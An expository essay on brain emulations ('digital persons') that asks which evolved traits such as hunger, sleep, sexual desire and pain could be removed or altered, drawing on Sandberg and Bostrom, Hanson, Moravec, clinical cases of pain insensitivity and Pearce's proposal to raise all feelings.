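# Digital minds without evolved human psychology: what could be removed, what needs would remain, and whether the result is a person

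## Digital persons, evolved traits and needs

A digital person is a mind with human-level thought that runs on a computer. Nobody has made one yet. Philosophers and futurists most often discuss copies of particular humans, which engineers would make by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it as software. Other digital persons might not be copies of any human.

A woman whose mind was copied into a computer might still get hungry and distracted at work after skipping a simulated breakfast. But the computer needs only electricity, so she would not starve, however long she went without eating. Hunger made her ancestors and her old body eat, but she no longer needs food. Many of her other evolved traits, such as pain, lust, fear of death and the wish to be liked, may also have lost their purpose. Writers on digital minds disagree about which of these she could lose, what the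 downsides of each loss would be, and whether the remaining mind would still matter morally or still be her.

### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the standard account of how to make such a copy. Technicians first scan the brain, most likely by fixing it chemically, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each slice under a microscope, which destroys the original. Software then traces every neuron and connection in the images and builds a model in which each part has a rule for how it responds to signals. Finally, a computer runs the model, updating the state of every part from moment to moment. Writers call the result an emulation or an upload. The economist Robin Hanson shortened "brain emulation" to "em", and in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* he compared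 the process to porting software from an old computer to a new one.

An emulation has to do more than act like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom give a definition in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The system follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

One system simulates another if, given the same inputs and a closely matching starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if its states also change according to the same internal rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track its original exactly. In practice, the copy would only have to stay within the range of what the original might have done.

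Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The same difference applies to hunger, because the diary model could complain convincingly about a late lunch even though nothing inside it keeps track of food.

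No laboratory is close to emulating a human. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest samples from mice and humans measured about a cubic millimetre, and nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned a fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 model neurons, without fitting any parameters, and put it in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18 per cent when they scrambled the wiring. The team acknowledged that a hand-written rule computed the turns. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly* and found that the network contributed a single number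 to that rule. With the number fixed, a scrambled network navigated as well as the real one. Muñoz Arias also ran two fly connectomes, which produced feeding commands and leg reflexes but no coordinated walking or stable flight. Researchers cited in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) nonetheless expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. They expect a human emulation, with 86 billion neurons to the fly's 140,000, in a few decades.

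### Why a faithful copy gets hungry

A mind might be expected to lose its appetites when it leaves its body. In *Would human uploads have emotions?* (2024), BillK, a contributor to a futurist mailing list, argued that evolution produced the hormone system to drive emotional reactions, and that each upload would have to run its own version of that system to keep having them. In his view, an upload has no body to protect from danger, so it doesn't need the system and can rely on better reasoning instead.

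BillK is right about what emotions would require but draws the wrong conclusion, at least for a faithful copy, because a copy keeps mechanisms that no longer have a use. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal, engineers would copy the brain from a complete list of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes, without needing to know what any region is for. They would reproduce the circuits for hunger and fear along with everything else, because they would have to identify those circuits before they could leave them out.

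An emulation would also need hormones and similar chemicals. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that it would probably have to include every neuromodulator, a chemical that adjusts how whole populations of neurons respond, because neuromodulators affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Researchers knew of more than 200 in 2008 and were still finding others. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also counts modulatory systems among the components that any viable emulation must have. An upload without them would be a failed copy, and there is no reason to expect it to resemble an emotionless version of the original person.

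Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, assumes that a digital copy of a person would react as that person does. He asks readers to picture a simulation of themselves in a virtual world, responding to hunger, weather and an inbox exactly as they would. If the copy puts a hand on a virtual stove, its brain model receives the signals a burnt hand would send and returns the signals that produce an "Ow!" and a jerk of the arm. Karnofsky considers whether the copy feels pain a philosophical question, and he thinks it does. He imagines replacing the neurons in his head, one at a time, with electronic devices that have the same inputs and outputs, so that his behaviour could not change at any point. If his feelings had dimmed along the way, he argues, he would have noticed, and that would have changed something he said or did. The weakest step in this argument is from dimming to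 noticing. It won't persuade someone who thinks experience could fade while all the brain's signalling, including every report of vivid experience, continued unchanged. The narrower conclusion, that the copy would act hungry, say it was hungry and organise its afternoon around food, requires only that the copy be accurate.

However, hunger depends on signals from the body as well as on the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly divide the software into three parts: a brain emulator that runs the brain model, a body simulator that supplies sensations and turns motor signals into movement, and an environment simulator that provides the world. The body simulator may also supply information about the body's internal state, such as blood glucose. In the notation above, the machinery of hunger is in f, and the signals of an empty stomach enter through I. Engineers could therefore leave the brain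 model untouched and feed it the signals of a permanently well-fed body. Sandberg and Bostrom treat a realistic response to hunger and eating as optional, and suggest that simple models of nutrients and hormones would be enough to produce one. Removing the simulated body altogether would be riskier. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that a transplanted human mind would need at least the illusion of a body to stay sane. Even a permanently well-fed copy would still have the hunger drive, though nothing would trigger it, and a change to the body simulator could bring the hunger back.

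### Drives, emotions and needs

Hunger, fear and friendliness are evolved traits, meaning drives, emotions or dispositions that humans have because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A drive is an internal mechanism that detects a lack and pushes the creature to correct it. An emotion, such as fear or anger, is a broader reaction to a situation that usually combines a feeling with a change in attention and a readiness to act. Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant feeling itself, and its valence is whether it feels good or bad. At least in principle, a system can have some of these without the others. A thermostat detects a lack of heat and corrects it, presumably without any unpleasant feeling. David Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcan" is an imagined being that consciously thinks and acts but has no affect.

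The simulated flies show that a brain model can have a reflex without a drive. In both fly projects, sugar on the mouthparts activated the motor neuron that extends the proboscis. Neither model included a signal for whether the fly had eaten, so the response could not depend on hunger. In Minnick and colleagues' network, water alone did not activate that neuron, although a thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water. The reason is uncertain. The model has no neuromodulation, so the absence of thirst might explain the result, but an earlier fly brain model built on the same neuron equations did respond to water.

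A need is something a being must have to exist, function or fare well, whether or not it feels any drive towards it. Thirst, for example, is a drive that serves the need for water balance. The body needs the concentration of dissolved particles in its blood to stay within a narrow range. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts by Slime Mold Time Mold that models the mind as a bundle of control systems, puts this range at roughly 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. On this account, a "governor" in the brain compares the actual concentration with this target range, and thirst is the error, or the gap between them. This error pushes the person to drink, and drinking closes the gap and ends the thirst.

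Slime Mold Time Mold extends the idea to every emotion, proposing that each is the error signal of some drive, but concedes that happiness and curiosity do not seem to fit. The proposal is a bold conjecture, and the distinction between an alarm and the thing it guards does not depend on it.

Humans have some needs that they feel no drive to meet. Sailors with scurvy were dying from a lack of vitamin C, but as far as anyone knows they did not crave lemons, which helps explain why the cure took so long to find. Slime Mold Time Mold suggests that humans inherited no drive to seek the vitamin because nearly any fresh diet contains enough of it and most mammals make their own. Humans also seem to lack a drive for vitamin B12, sunlight and perhaps iodine, although the evidence for B12 is a single anecdote about a tired vegetarian friend and the evidence on iodine is thin.

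A digital person would have both kinds of mismatch. The copied woman's thirst can be as strong as ever, though she has no blood to dilute. She also has needs that no feeling alerts her to, since her computer must have power and somebody must keep choosing to run it. In Karnofsky's sketch of a well-regulated future, digital people start life with a long prepaid contract with a server company and later work to pay for more time. If her contract were about to lapse, or the cooling system to fail, she would feel nothing, because her feelings evolved in ancestors whose survival never depended on a server.

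### Three ways to a simpler mind

A digital person might remove traits from herself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* defines an emulation as truly behaving as a human would if she were running on a computer and free to modify herself. It also lists self-modification among the dangers, because fast, self-modified thinking could leave an upload both very powerful and cut off from humanity. Editing is also hard in practice, because it is possible to copy a brain accurately without knowing which parts can be removed. A digital person could save a backup and experiment, but her edited self would then decide whether to restore it, and might no longer want the traits she had lost.

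Other people might choose a digital person's traits. Karnofsky warns of a world in which server owners are allowed to run anything on their servers, and people copy minds to experiment on them or force them to work. Such owners could edit a mind. They could also make many copies of people whose temperaments suit them, as employers might, which requires no knowledge of how the brain works. Parents would have gentler motives. Karnofsky imagines a couple who combine their minds into a digital child and arrange that when the child's brain sends a signal to poop, a rainbow comes out instead. This edit is shallow because it leaves the urge intact and changes only its result in the virtual world.

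Designers could also build a mind that never had these traits. Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that digital people, around the time they become possible, will differ a good deal from today's humans. He requires them to have moral value and to be at least as capable as people are now, but not to derive from human brains. He also allows that some systems might be highly capable without feeling anything, while others might feel but have few skills. A designer who starts from scratch takes nothing away from an existing person, so there is nobody to consent beforehand or to ask whether she will survive the change. But the designer has to know what a mind requires, because there is no working original to copy.

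### Four questions about a trait

By whichever way a mind might come to lack a trait, the case for doing without it turns on four questions:

1. What problem did the trait solve for an organism?
2. Does a digital person still have that problem?
3. Could something cheaper solve it?
4. What else of value would go with it?

Whether a digital person still has the problem that thirst solved depends on how broadly one describes that problem. Thirst kept the blood from becoming too concentrated, and a digital person has no blood. But if the problem was running low on something the mind cannot do without, a digital person has it too, because it needs electricity and server time as a human needs water.

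The third question then matters more than the second. A less burdensome way to meet a need can use less computing, distract less or cause less misery. Humans already use simple substitutes where evolution supplied no drive, such as adding iodine to salt and setting phone reminders to go outside. For a digital mind that needs to maintain a server contract, a gauge and an automatic payment would work better than a feeling like thirst, and would not hurt.

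The last question is the hardest to answer in advance. Removing thirst would obviously also remove the pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day, but the other losses depend on how the brain is put together. Slime Mold Time Mold expects any need critical to survival to have several overlapping drives behind it, and suspects that "hunger" covers a dozen or more separate signals. If so, an editor could not remove hunger by deleting a single part. The chemical signals that carry a drive may also have other functions, so turning one down to reduce an appetite could also make the person slower to learn or stop them enjoying music.

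## Hunger, sleep, sex and the simulated body

Engineers could stop an emulation's hunger by changing the signals from her simulated body, without understanding her brain. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argued that emulations would give up the simulated body altogether because they couldn't afford to keep it.

### From a simulated body to no body

Moravec imagined a distant future in which computers fill most of the inhabited universe. Copied human minds live in these computers alongside programs that started out playing chess or doing engineering and became at least as clever as people. Both trade work for memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

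The human minds start at a disadvantage, which Moravec compared to that of a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. A chess program works directly on a compact mathematical description of the position, without a picture of a wooden board. A copied human needs a world she can see and handle, so her software has to present other programs as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounting entries as coins. She uses computing power both to create this scenery and to run the parts of her brain that turn it back into abstract ideas.

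To compete, she would first replace the body simulation and the parts of her mind that interpret raw sense data with simpler programs that had about the same effect on her consciousness. She would still see colours and faces, but the computer would generate only the details she noticed. She would then need less computing power, but programs that worked with the data directly would still outperform her. Next, she would buy replacements for her inner mental processes from the AIs, one at a time. Moravec thought the resulting mind would be wonderfully clear and broad, with no trace of a body, and that nobody could call it human, which leaves open whether it would still be a person.

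Hunger could survive the first step. If the replacement program reproduces what she used to experience, it will also reproduce the feeling of an empty stomach, unless somebody decides to leave that out. The second step threatens hunger more directly but is much harder, because somebody has to understand a human thought process well enough to replace it. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects the brain's complexity to rule out all but a limited set of tweaks. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. Hunger is common to most mammals, and he expects such features to be among the last to go.

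### What a body costs

Moravec estimated that a human brain would fit into less than 10^15 bits. He then supposed that a body and its surroundings would need a thousand times more storage, or 10^18 bits. On that assumption, about a thousand bodiless minds would fit into the storage needed for one human with a body. A city of a million people with bodies would need 10^24 bits. The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms, so if every hundred atoms stored one bit, it would have room for 10^30 such cities, or 10^33 if the inhabitants gave up their bodies and surroundings.

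These were guesses made in 1992, and Moravec offered the thousandfold figure for a body only as a supposition. Later estimates of the storage a brain needs are higher. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a forum post, counts 170 trillion synapses at roughly 100 bits each, or 1.7 × 10^16 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^16 bytes, or 8 × 10^16 bits, for a model that tracks the electrical state of every section of every neuron. Their figure is a thousand times higher for a model that also tracks proteins.

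They also thought simulating the body would take little computation. They left the body out of their storage figures, but they estimated that simulating all its muscles would take on the order of 100 trillion calculations per second, and a convincing environment for all the senses several hundred trillion. The brain would need 10^18 calculations per second if simple spiking neurons were enough, and 10^22 if it required detailed electrical models. If the body and environment together needed 600 trillion (6 × 10^14), they would add 0.06 per cent to the processing for the spiking model and almost nothing to that for the detailed one. They would make up a large share of the total only if a much cruder model sufficed, one that treats whole groups of neurons as single units and needs about 10^15 calculations per second.

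These figures don't strictly contradict Moravec's, because storage and processing are different. A virtual city might fill a lot of memory while most of it sat idle. But a million residents, each needing her own brain, could share one stored city.

If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, dropping the body would save very little, because the brain model accounts for most of the cost. The 2026 forum post puts the cost of running one emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and predicts that AI systems will do the same thinking for orders of magnitude less. At those prices, even a high-quality simulated stomach would add little to the total. Hanson also assumes that minds cost much more to run than scenery. In his scenario, emulations earn little more than the cost of their hardware but still live in very luxurious virtual surroundings, though they usually can't afford to fill them with intelligent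 background characters.

Turning data into scenery and back again would still take computing power, however little the simulated body itself needed. Moravec probably exaggerated how much. Human accountants already work with figures on a screen and do not need to see them as coins in a chest.

### Hunger and thirst

Saving computation is therefore a weak reason to remove hunger. A better one is that hunger is unpleasant and interrupts her work without serving any need she still has. Hanson expects even poor emulations to be free from physical hunger, exhaustion and sickness.

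Many of the signals behind hunger start in the body, so a body simulator that kept sending the signals of a recent meal could quiet them all at once. It would not stop every desire for food, though. People who have just finished a large meal still want cake when they see it, and the simulated person would too.

An emulation might lose the pleasure of eating if her body is simulated in too little detail. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the experience of food combines taste, smell and texture, and that a plausible meal may need an especially detailed physical model of whatever is in the mouth. Simulating smell also means choosing which molecules to include, since humans have about 350 working genes for smell receptors. A feeling of fullness requires none of this. An emulation who never felt hungry might also enjoy her dinner less, so she may prefer to switch her appetite on for half an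 hour beforehand.

Thirst is even easier to manage. The body simulator can keep her blood at a normal concentration and let the concentration rise for a while when she wants to enjoy a cold drink.

### Sleep and fatigue

Changing the simulated body's signals would probably not abolish tiredness, because much of what makes a person tired happens in the brain, and a faithful emulation would copy those processes too. An emulated person could spend the day reading in a virtual armchair and still be sleepy by evening.

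The tiredness that builds up over an hour or two of work is different from the need for a night's sleep. Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review: Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's figures for the first kind. Mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores it at 1 per cent a minute. Suppose an emulation works for w minutes and then rests for r minutes, until she has fully recovered. The loss must equal the recovery:

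0.1w = 1r, so r = w/10.

She spends r/(w + r) = (w/10)/(11w/10) = 1/11 of her time resting, or about 9 per cent. Hanson rounds this to a tenth of the workday. He thinks emulations might work 12 hours a day, in which case breaks would take up about 65 minutes. If she worked for an hour without a break, her performance would be down 6 per cent by the end and 3 per cent on average. The calculation assumes that fatigue builds up at a constant rate and that a short break undoes all of it. That can't be true for very long, because people also need sleep.

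Sleep takes up much more time than breaks do, about a third of the day for someone who sleeps eight hours. Alexander describes how an employer could avoid nearly all of it, for example with a surgeon whose operations are unconnected from one day to the next. The employer lets her sleep for one full night, saves a copy of her in the morning, and puts her to work. When she gets tired, she finishes her current operation, and the employer deletes her and starts the saved copy, who has just woken up and believes it is still that first morning. If each copy works for 16 hours, one night's sleep followed by 100 shifts means 8 hours of sleep in 1,608, or 0.5 per cent.

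The same method can replace breaks. Hanson expects emulations to do most of their work as "spurs", which are copies made for a short task and then ended or retired. Many of these tasks would take about an hour, roughly as long as a person can work before needing a rest.

The surgeon loses everything she would have learned. After 100 shifts her copies have operated for 1,600 hours, but the copy who starts the next shift is no better than the first. If a patient bled unexpectedly yesterday, the new copy doesn't remember it. She could read her predecessor's notes, but notes are a poor way to pass on a manual skill. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the task. He also thinks emulations would see the end of a spur as forgetting rather than death, but that depends on a view of personal identity that many people don't share.

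The surgeon's problem is hard to avoid, because learning is part of what sleep is for. According to the 2026 forum post, going without sleep severely impairs the brain's ability to turn recent experience into lasting memory, a process that involves making new proteins. A digital person who learns may therefore still have the problem that sleep solves. A brain model can avoid it, but only by leaving out learning. When Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power that emulations would need, they used models without long-term changes in the connections between neurons. Such a model might have no memories to process overnight, but it also couldn't form lasting ones, such as the memory of a new colleague's name.

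A gentler solution is to run her faster while she sleeps. Alexander suggests speeding up an emulation a thousandfold for a week's holiday, so that she is back at work about ten minutes later. At that speed, eight hours of sleep would take 29 seconds, and she would keep her memories. This saves time but no computing, because the cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to speed. To save computing as well, engineers would have to find out which processes in the sleeping brain are useful and run only those.

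### Sexual desire

Sexual desire led people's ancestors to reproduce, but emulations can reproduce by copying themselves. Hanson therefore expects sex to become more a matter of individual choice. He thinks some emulations might suppress their sexual desire, with effects like those seen in eunuchs, but he expects most to keep wanting sex and lasting romantic relationships.

Sexual desire would be harder to switch off than hunger. An emulation stops being hungry when her brain receives the signals of a full stomach, but going without sex doesn't deplete anything in the body, so there is no equivalent signal to send. Engineers could lower the sex hormones in her simulated blood, which would probably weaken her desire. But these hormones also affect mood and energy, so lowering them might leave her in a worse mood or with less energy.

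She would also find it harder to predict what else she would lose by removing sexual desire. If she gave up meals for good, she would lose some pleasure and some company at the table. Desire is part of how people fall in love and often part of why they stay together, so removing it could affect a partner too. A woman married for twenty years might remove it and find her affection for her husband unchanged, or find that the affection had depended on it.

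It might be easier to satisfy sexual desire than to remove it. Hanson predicts that emulations will be extremely good-looking in virtual reality, and that some will make themselves available as "open source" lovers whom anyone may copy, which would give every emulation at least one attractive option. But a lover, unlike a virtual dinner, needs a mind, and running a second emulation at the same speed takes about as much computing power as running the first. Hanson thinks emulations are more likely to have a reduced interest in sex than none at all.

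### Whether a mind needs a body

Most of these changes assume that the emulation still has a simulated body whose signals engineers can adjust. Moravec argued that a human mind needs at least the illusion of a body, and he cited sensory deprivation as evidence. He claimed that after twelve hours of floating in warm salt water in a dark, silent tank, the mind starts to hallucinate because it is so short of signals that it begins to find meaning in random noise. This is why the emulation he describes removes her body simulation only when a simpler program can supply much the same experience.

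Experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 18 people prone to hallucinations and 18 who were not under normal conditions, in a secluded office, and in a setting that cut out light and sound. Both groups reported slightly more distorted perceptions and slightly less pleasure in the office than under normal conditions, and both effects were larger without light and sound. Perceptual distortions increased most in the hallucination-prone group. Even a brief session can therefore affect perception, but people differ a good deal in how strongly they react, and seclusion alone seems to account for some of the effect.

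Some volunteers may also report things that didn't happen to them. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* describes an experiment by Merckelbach and van de Ven, who used white noise to prompt reports of hallucinations. A tendency to fantasise predicted these reports better than a disposition to hallucinate did. Fantasy-prone people may agree too readily that they have had odd experiences, or they may really hallucinate more easily.

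*Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that people who went without sight, sound and touch for longer periods, up to seven days, became more suggestible. Some of the psychiatrist Donald Ewen Cameron's deprivation studies lasted up to 35 days, according to *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron*. But he also used drugs and hypnosis to break down his patients, so his work is nearly useless for judging the effects of deprivation alone.

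The input also has to vary. *A phenomenology of meditation-induced light experiences* distinguishes sensory deprivation from perceptual isolation, in which people receive stimulation that never changes or has no structure. Their brains come to filter it out, so the effects can resemble those of reduced input. A body simulator that sent the same hum and grey light all day would not keep an emulation well.

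The experiments are good evidence that a human mind needs a continuing supply of varied, structured input, but not that it needs a living body. All the volunteers had living bodies, and their perceptions became distorted anyway. They lacked things to see and hear, which a computer can provide.

The input probably doesn't have to be very accurate either. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" simulation, which gives an emulation enough information to function, from a "convincing" one, which she could hardly tell from reality. They cite evidence that people accept changes of 20 per cent in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and 3 per cent when they are. This supports Moravec's idea that a computer could generate only the details she notices. They think a person could perhaps adapt to merely adequate surroundings but would probably find them confining, so her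 long-term well-being might depend on convincing ones.

People in a deprivation tank can still feel the inside of their bodies, and some neuroscientists think these feelings matter most. Anil Seth argues that emotion and the sense of self are based on interoception, the brain's sensing of the heartbeat, breathing, gut and other internal conditions. In his view, the brain constantly predicts these signals to keep the body alive, and emotions are what this regulation feels like. He also argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, and doubts that a simulated brain would be conscious.

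Simulating the body can address part of this objection. If fear depends on signals from a racing heart and a tight stomach, the simulator can send those signals. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the case for doing this. Hormones and other substances from the body constantly affect the brain, so an emulation might need a copy of the original person's internal chemistry to keep her temperament and drives. But if feeling depends on being alive, better signals won't help. A critic of Seth can reply that a brain only ever receives signals, and would respond the same way whether they came from a real heart or a simulated one. Seth answers that brain cells are themselves alive, and that what they compute may not be separable from how they keep themselves going. This dispute is about whether the emulation would feel anything, not how she would behave.

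People with injuries high in the spinal cord provide a partial test of the claim about signals. They have lost most feeling and movement below the neck, yet they still fall in love, get angry and know who they are. Some accounts describe their emotions as less intense than other people's, but the findings conflict. Even if they are right, losing many of the body's signals weakens emotion but does not eliminate it. The test is only partial because the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood.

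Locked-in syndrome is a better test of whether a mind needs to act through a body. Damage to the brainstem leaves these patients awake and aware but unable to move much except their eyes, and some spell out their thoughts and feelings with eye movements. Many can still feel their bodies, so their condition is weaker evidence about interoception. Patients with either condition have living bodies, so neither condition can show whether a mind needs to be alive.

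But Zanichelli and colleagues also report that people keep their memories and identity after losing limbs or having surgeons replace organs and even parts of the ear. An emulation could probably manage with a simpler body than the original person's, although Sandberg and Bostrom warn that she might need time to learn to use it.

All of this evidence comes from brains that developed inside bodies. A mind built from scratch might not need a heartbeat or a view, just as a chess program doesn't. For a copied human, the cautious choice would be to keep the breathing, heartbeat and view, and to set her blood sugar to the level of someone who has recently eaten.

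## Pain and suffering: removing them or shifting the scale

Engineers could spare an emulation physical pain in the same way as hunger, by having the body simulator stop sending the signals. But the emulation might want to keep pain's quick warning that something is wrong, without the suffering. When a cook touches a hot pan, nerves in her hand detect the damage, her attention jumps to her fingers, and the burn feels bad. The detection, called nociception, can happen without any feeling, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient under general anaesthetic. A few rare medical conditions show how far detection, attention and suffering can be separated in humans.

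### Born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain don't receive pain signals, so injuries don't hurt or grab their attention. One form comes from mutations in the gene SCN9A, which disable a channel that nerve cells need to pass on pain signals. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers while teething at six months and showed no distress. She later scraped her feet while learning to walk and bit her tongue until it ulcerated. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but because the foot was red and didn't hurt, doctors mistook the break for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. By five, adults had reasoned with her and taught her not to bite her fingers. She also gets upset when she sees blood.

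Other patients have been harmed more. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* covers five people with a mutation in a different gene. Three bit off the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken limbs. The damage can continue into adulthood. The middle-aged patient in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* had ulcers and several swollen, deformed joints.

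The most dangerous form of congenital insensitivity to pain also stops people sweating. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, early observations suggested that nearly 20 per cent of children with this form died before the age of three, although better care has since improved their chances. Children who can't sweat can die of overheating, so a lack of pain doesn't explain all of these deaths.

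### Pain that patients do not mind

Patients with pain asymbolia can tell a sharp object from a blunt one and recognise that something is painful, but they don't seem to mind it. Schilder and Stengel described a case in 1928. Their patient hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her, and she never tried to avoid it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of cases reported so far at about 30.

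In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all with strokes. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they did not pull away from painful stimuli or react normally to threatening gestures, and five also ignored spoken threats. They didn't appear worried about this and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

Patients with pain asymbolia had information about damage to their bodies but did not act on it. If they had lost only the badness of pain, their case would be a warning against replacing pain with painless information about damage. But they also ignored threatening gestures, and because such gestures don't hurt, the loss of pain's badness can't by itself explain why. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that they had lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. On his account, a digital person who lost only the badness of pain need not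 become as helpless as they were, provided she still cared about whatever the signals were meant to protect.

Philosophers still disagree about whether these patients feel pain at all. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, argue that they do, but think the dispute depends partly on how neurologists should classify the condition. The clinical evidence is also limited. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that Berthier's team tested patients soon after their strokes, and that the damage often extended beyond the insula, the region the team suspected. Nobody has since replicated the finding in patients with insula damage. The patient in that report still responded emotionally to pain despite extensive damage to the insula and two other regions associated with emotion.

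### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron felt almost no pain and reported no anxiety, yet she lived an active life and seemed to enjoy it. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) describe her, without naming her, in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*. She came to their attention at 66, when she had a hand operation that is normally very painful. Afterwards she took nothing stronger than paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. After a hip replacement the year before, all her pain scores had been 0 except for a single 1.

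She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that extremely hot chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth. Habib and colleagues call her happy, talkative and optimistic, but they did not measure how much pleasure she felt, and her depression score shows only that she wasn't miserable.

She often didn't notice a burn until she smelled her own flesh burning, and she had scars on her arms and hands. By the time surgeons replaced her hip, the joint had degenerated severely without hurting. But she was much better off than many people born unable to feel pain, perhaps because she could still feel some things that they can't, or because her wounds healed unusually quickly.

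Habib and colleagues traced her condition to two genetic variants that reduce the breakdown of anandamide, a chemical that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She had 70 per cent more of it in her blood than the people they compared her with, and about three times as much of two related substances. The same chemical system affects anxiety, memory and wound healing, which may explain why she also forgot words in the middle of sentences and mislaid her keys. Mice with similar changes have short-term memory problems, but many people in their sixties are forgetful, and one patient isn't enough to show that the variants caused her lapses. If the link is real, an engineer who copied her chemistry into an emulation to remove pain and anxiety might make the emulation forgetful too.

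### Harm without tissue

Burns, broken bones, bitten tongues and worn joints all require tissue. A virtual stove does not have to burn anyone, and a simulated hip does not have to wear out, so an emulation could lose physical pain without suffering most of the injuries that these patients did. If she sometimes controlled a robot, she would need to know when she had damaged it, but she could learn that from a gauge.

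She would still be vulnerable to other kinds of damage, such as a failing disk, a corrupted memory or an unauthorised change to her software. Human pain doesn't detect these, so keeping it wouldn't help. She would need monitoring software and a reason to respond to what it found. The British girl's progress is encouraging, because she learned to protect her fingers without pain, from explanations and perhaps from her dislike of blood. But explanations didn't help when she broke her foot, because nobody knew there was anything to look for. Monitoring software would have an advantage over her parents and doctors because it could check for faults continually.

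Changing the body simulator might not remove every physical pain. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* mentions that the first person described, in 1932, as unable to feel pain still had headaches. Changing the simulator would also do very little for grief, shame or despair, which don't depend on an injury to the body. Engineers would have to alter the brain model itself to remove those.

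### Pearce's proposal

One option is to remove unpleasant feelings from a digital mind and leave the pleasant ones as they are. Another is to keep the differences between feelings but raise all of them, as the philosopher David Pearce wants to do. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in all sentient creatures. People would still have better and worse experiences, but even the worst would be pleasant. A burn that now causes agony would instead make someone less blissful, and she would move her hand to feel better again. Pearce calls this being motivated by gradients of well-being.

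Pearce also suggests that, in a living body, engineers could take the nerves that signal damage, which normally connect to cells that produce pain, and connect them instead to cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. A child would then learn both to avoid injury and to seek pleasure. He adds that simple robots already learn to avoid harmful things, presumably without feeling anything. This shows that avoiding damage doesn't require suffering, but it doesn't show that a creature with feelings could get by with only pleasant ones.

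Pearce meant his proposal for biological beings and is wary of digital minds. In BLTC's *Utopian Neuroscience*, a talk he wrote in 2008, he warns that uploading might produce minds with no consciousness, and says that uploading could almost certainly abolish suffering "one way or the other". But if emulations can feel, his proposal might be easier to try on them than on people, because engineers could change the connections in a brain model directly and restore a backup if the change went wrong.

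### The arithmetic of a shift

A simple model of decision-making shows why raising every feeling might leave behaviour unchanged. Suppose an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. If the policy brings rewards r(0), r(1), r(2) and so on for ever, its value is

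V = r(0) + g·r(1) + g²·r(2) + …

Now add a constant c to the reward at every step. The new value is

V′ = V + c(1 + g + g² + …) = V + c/(1 − g).

The extra amount, c/(1 − g), is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change.

For example, suppose a digital worker can spend her time on a dull task, with a reward of −2 at each step, or a nasty one, with a reward of −5. If the discount factor g is 0.9, the dull task is worth −2/0.1 = −20 and the nasty one −50. Adding 10 to every reward changes the rewards to 8 and 5, and the tasks' values to 80 and 50. The dull task is worth 30 more than the nasty one both before and after the shift, so she still prefers it.

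By contrast, setting every negative reward to zero would make both tasks worth nothing, so she would have no reason to prefer the dull one. She would be a little like a child who cannot feel the difference between a graze and a broken foot.

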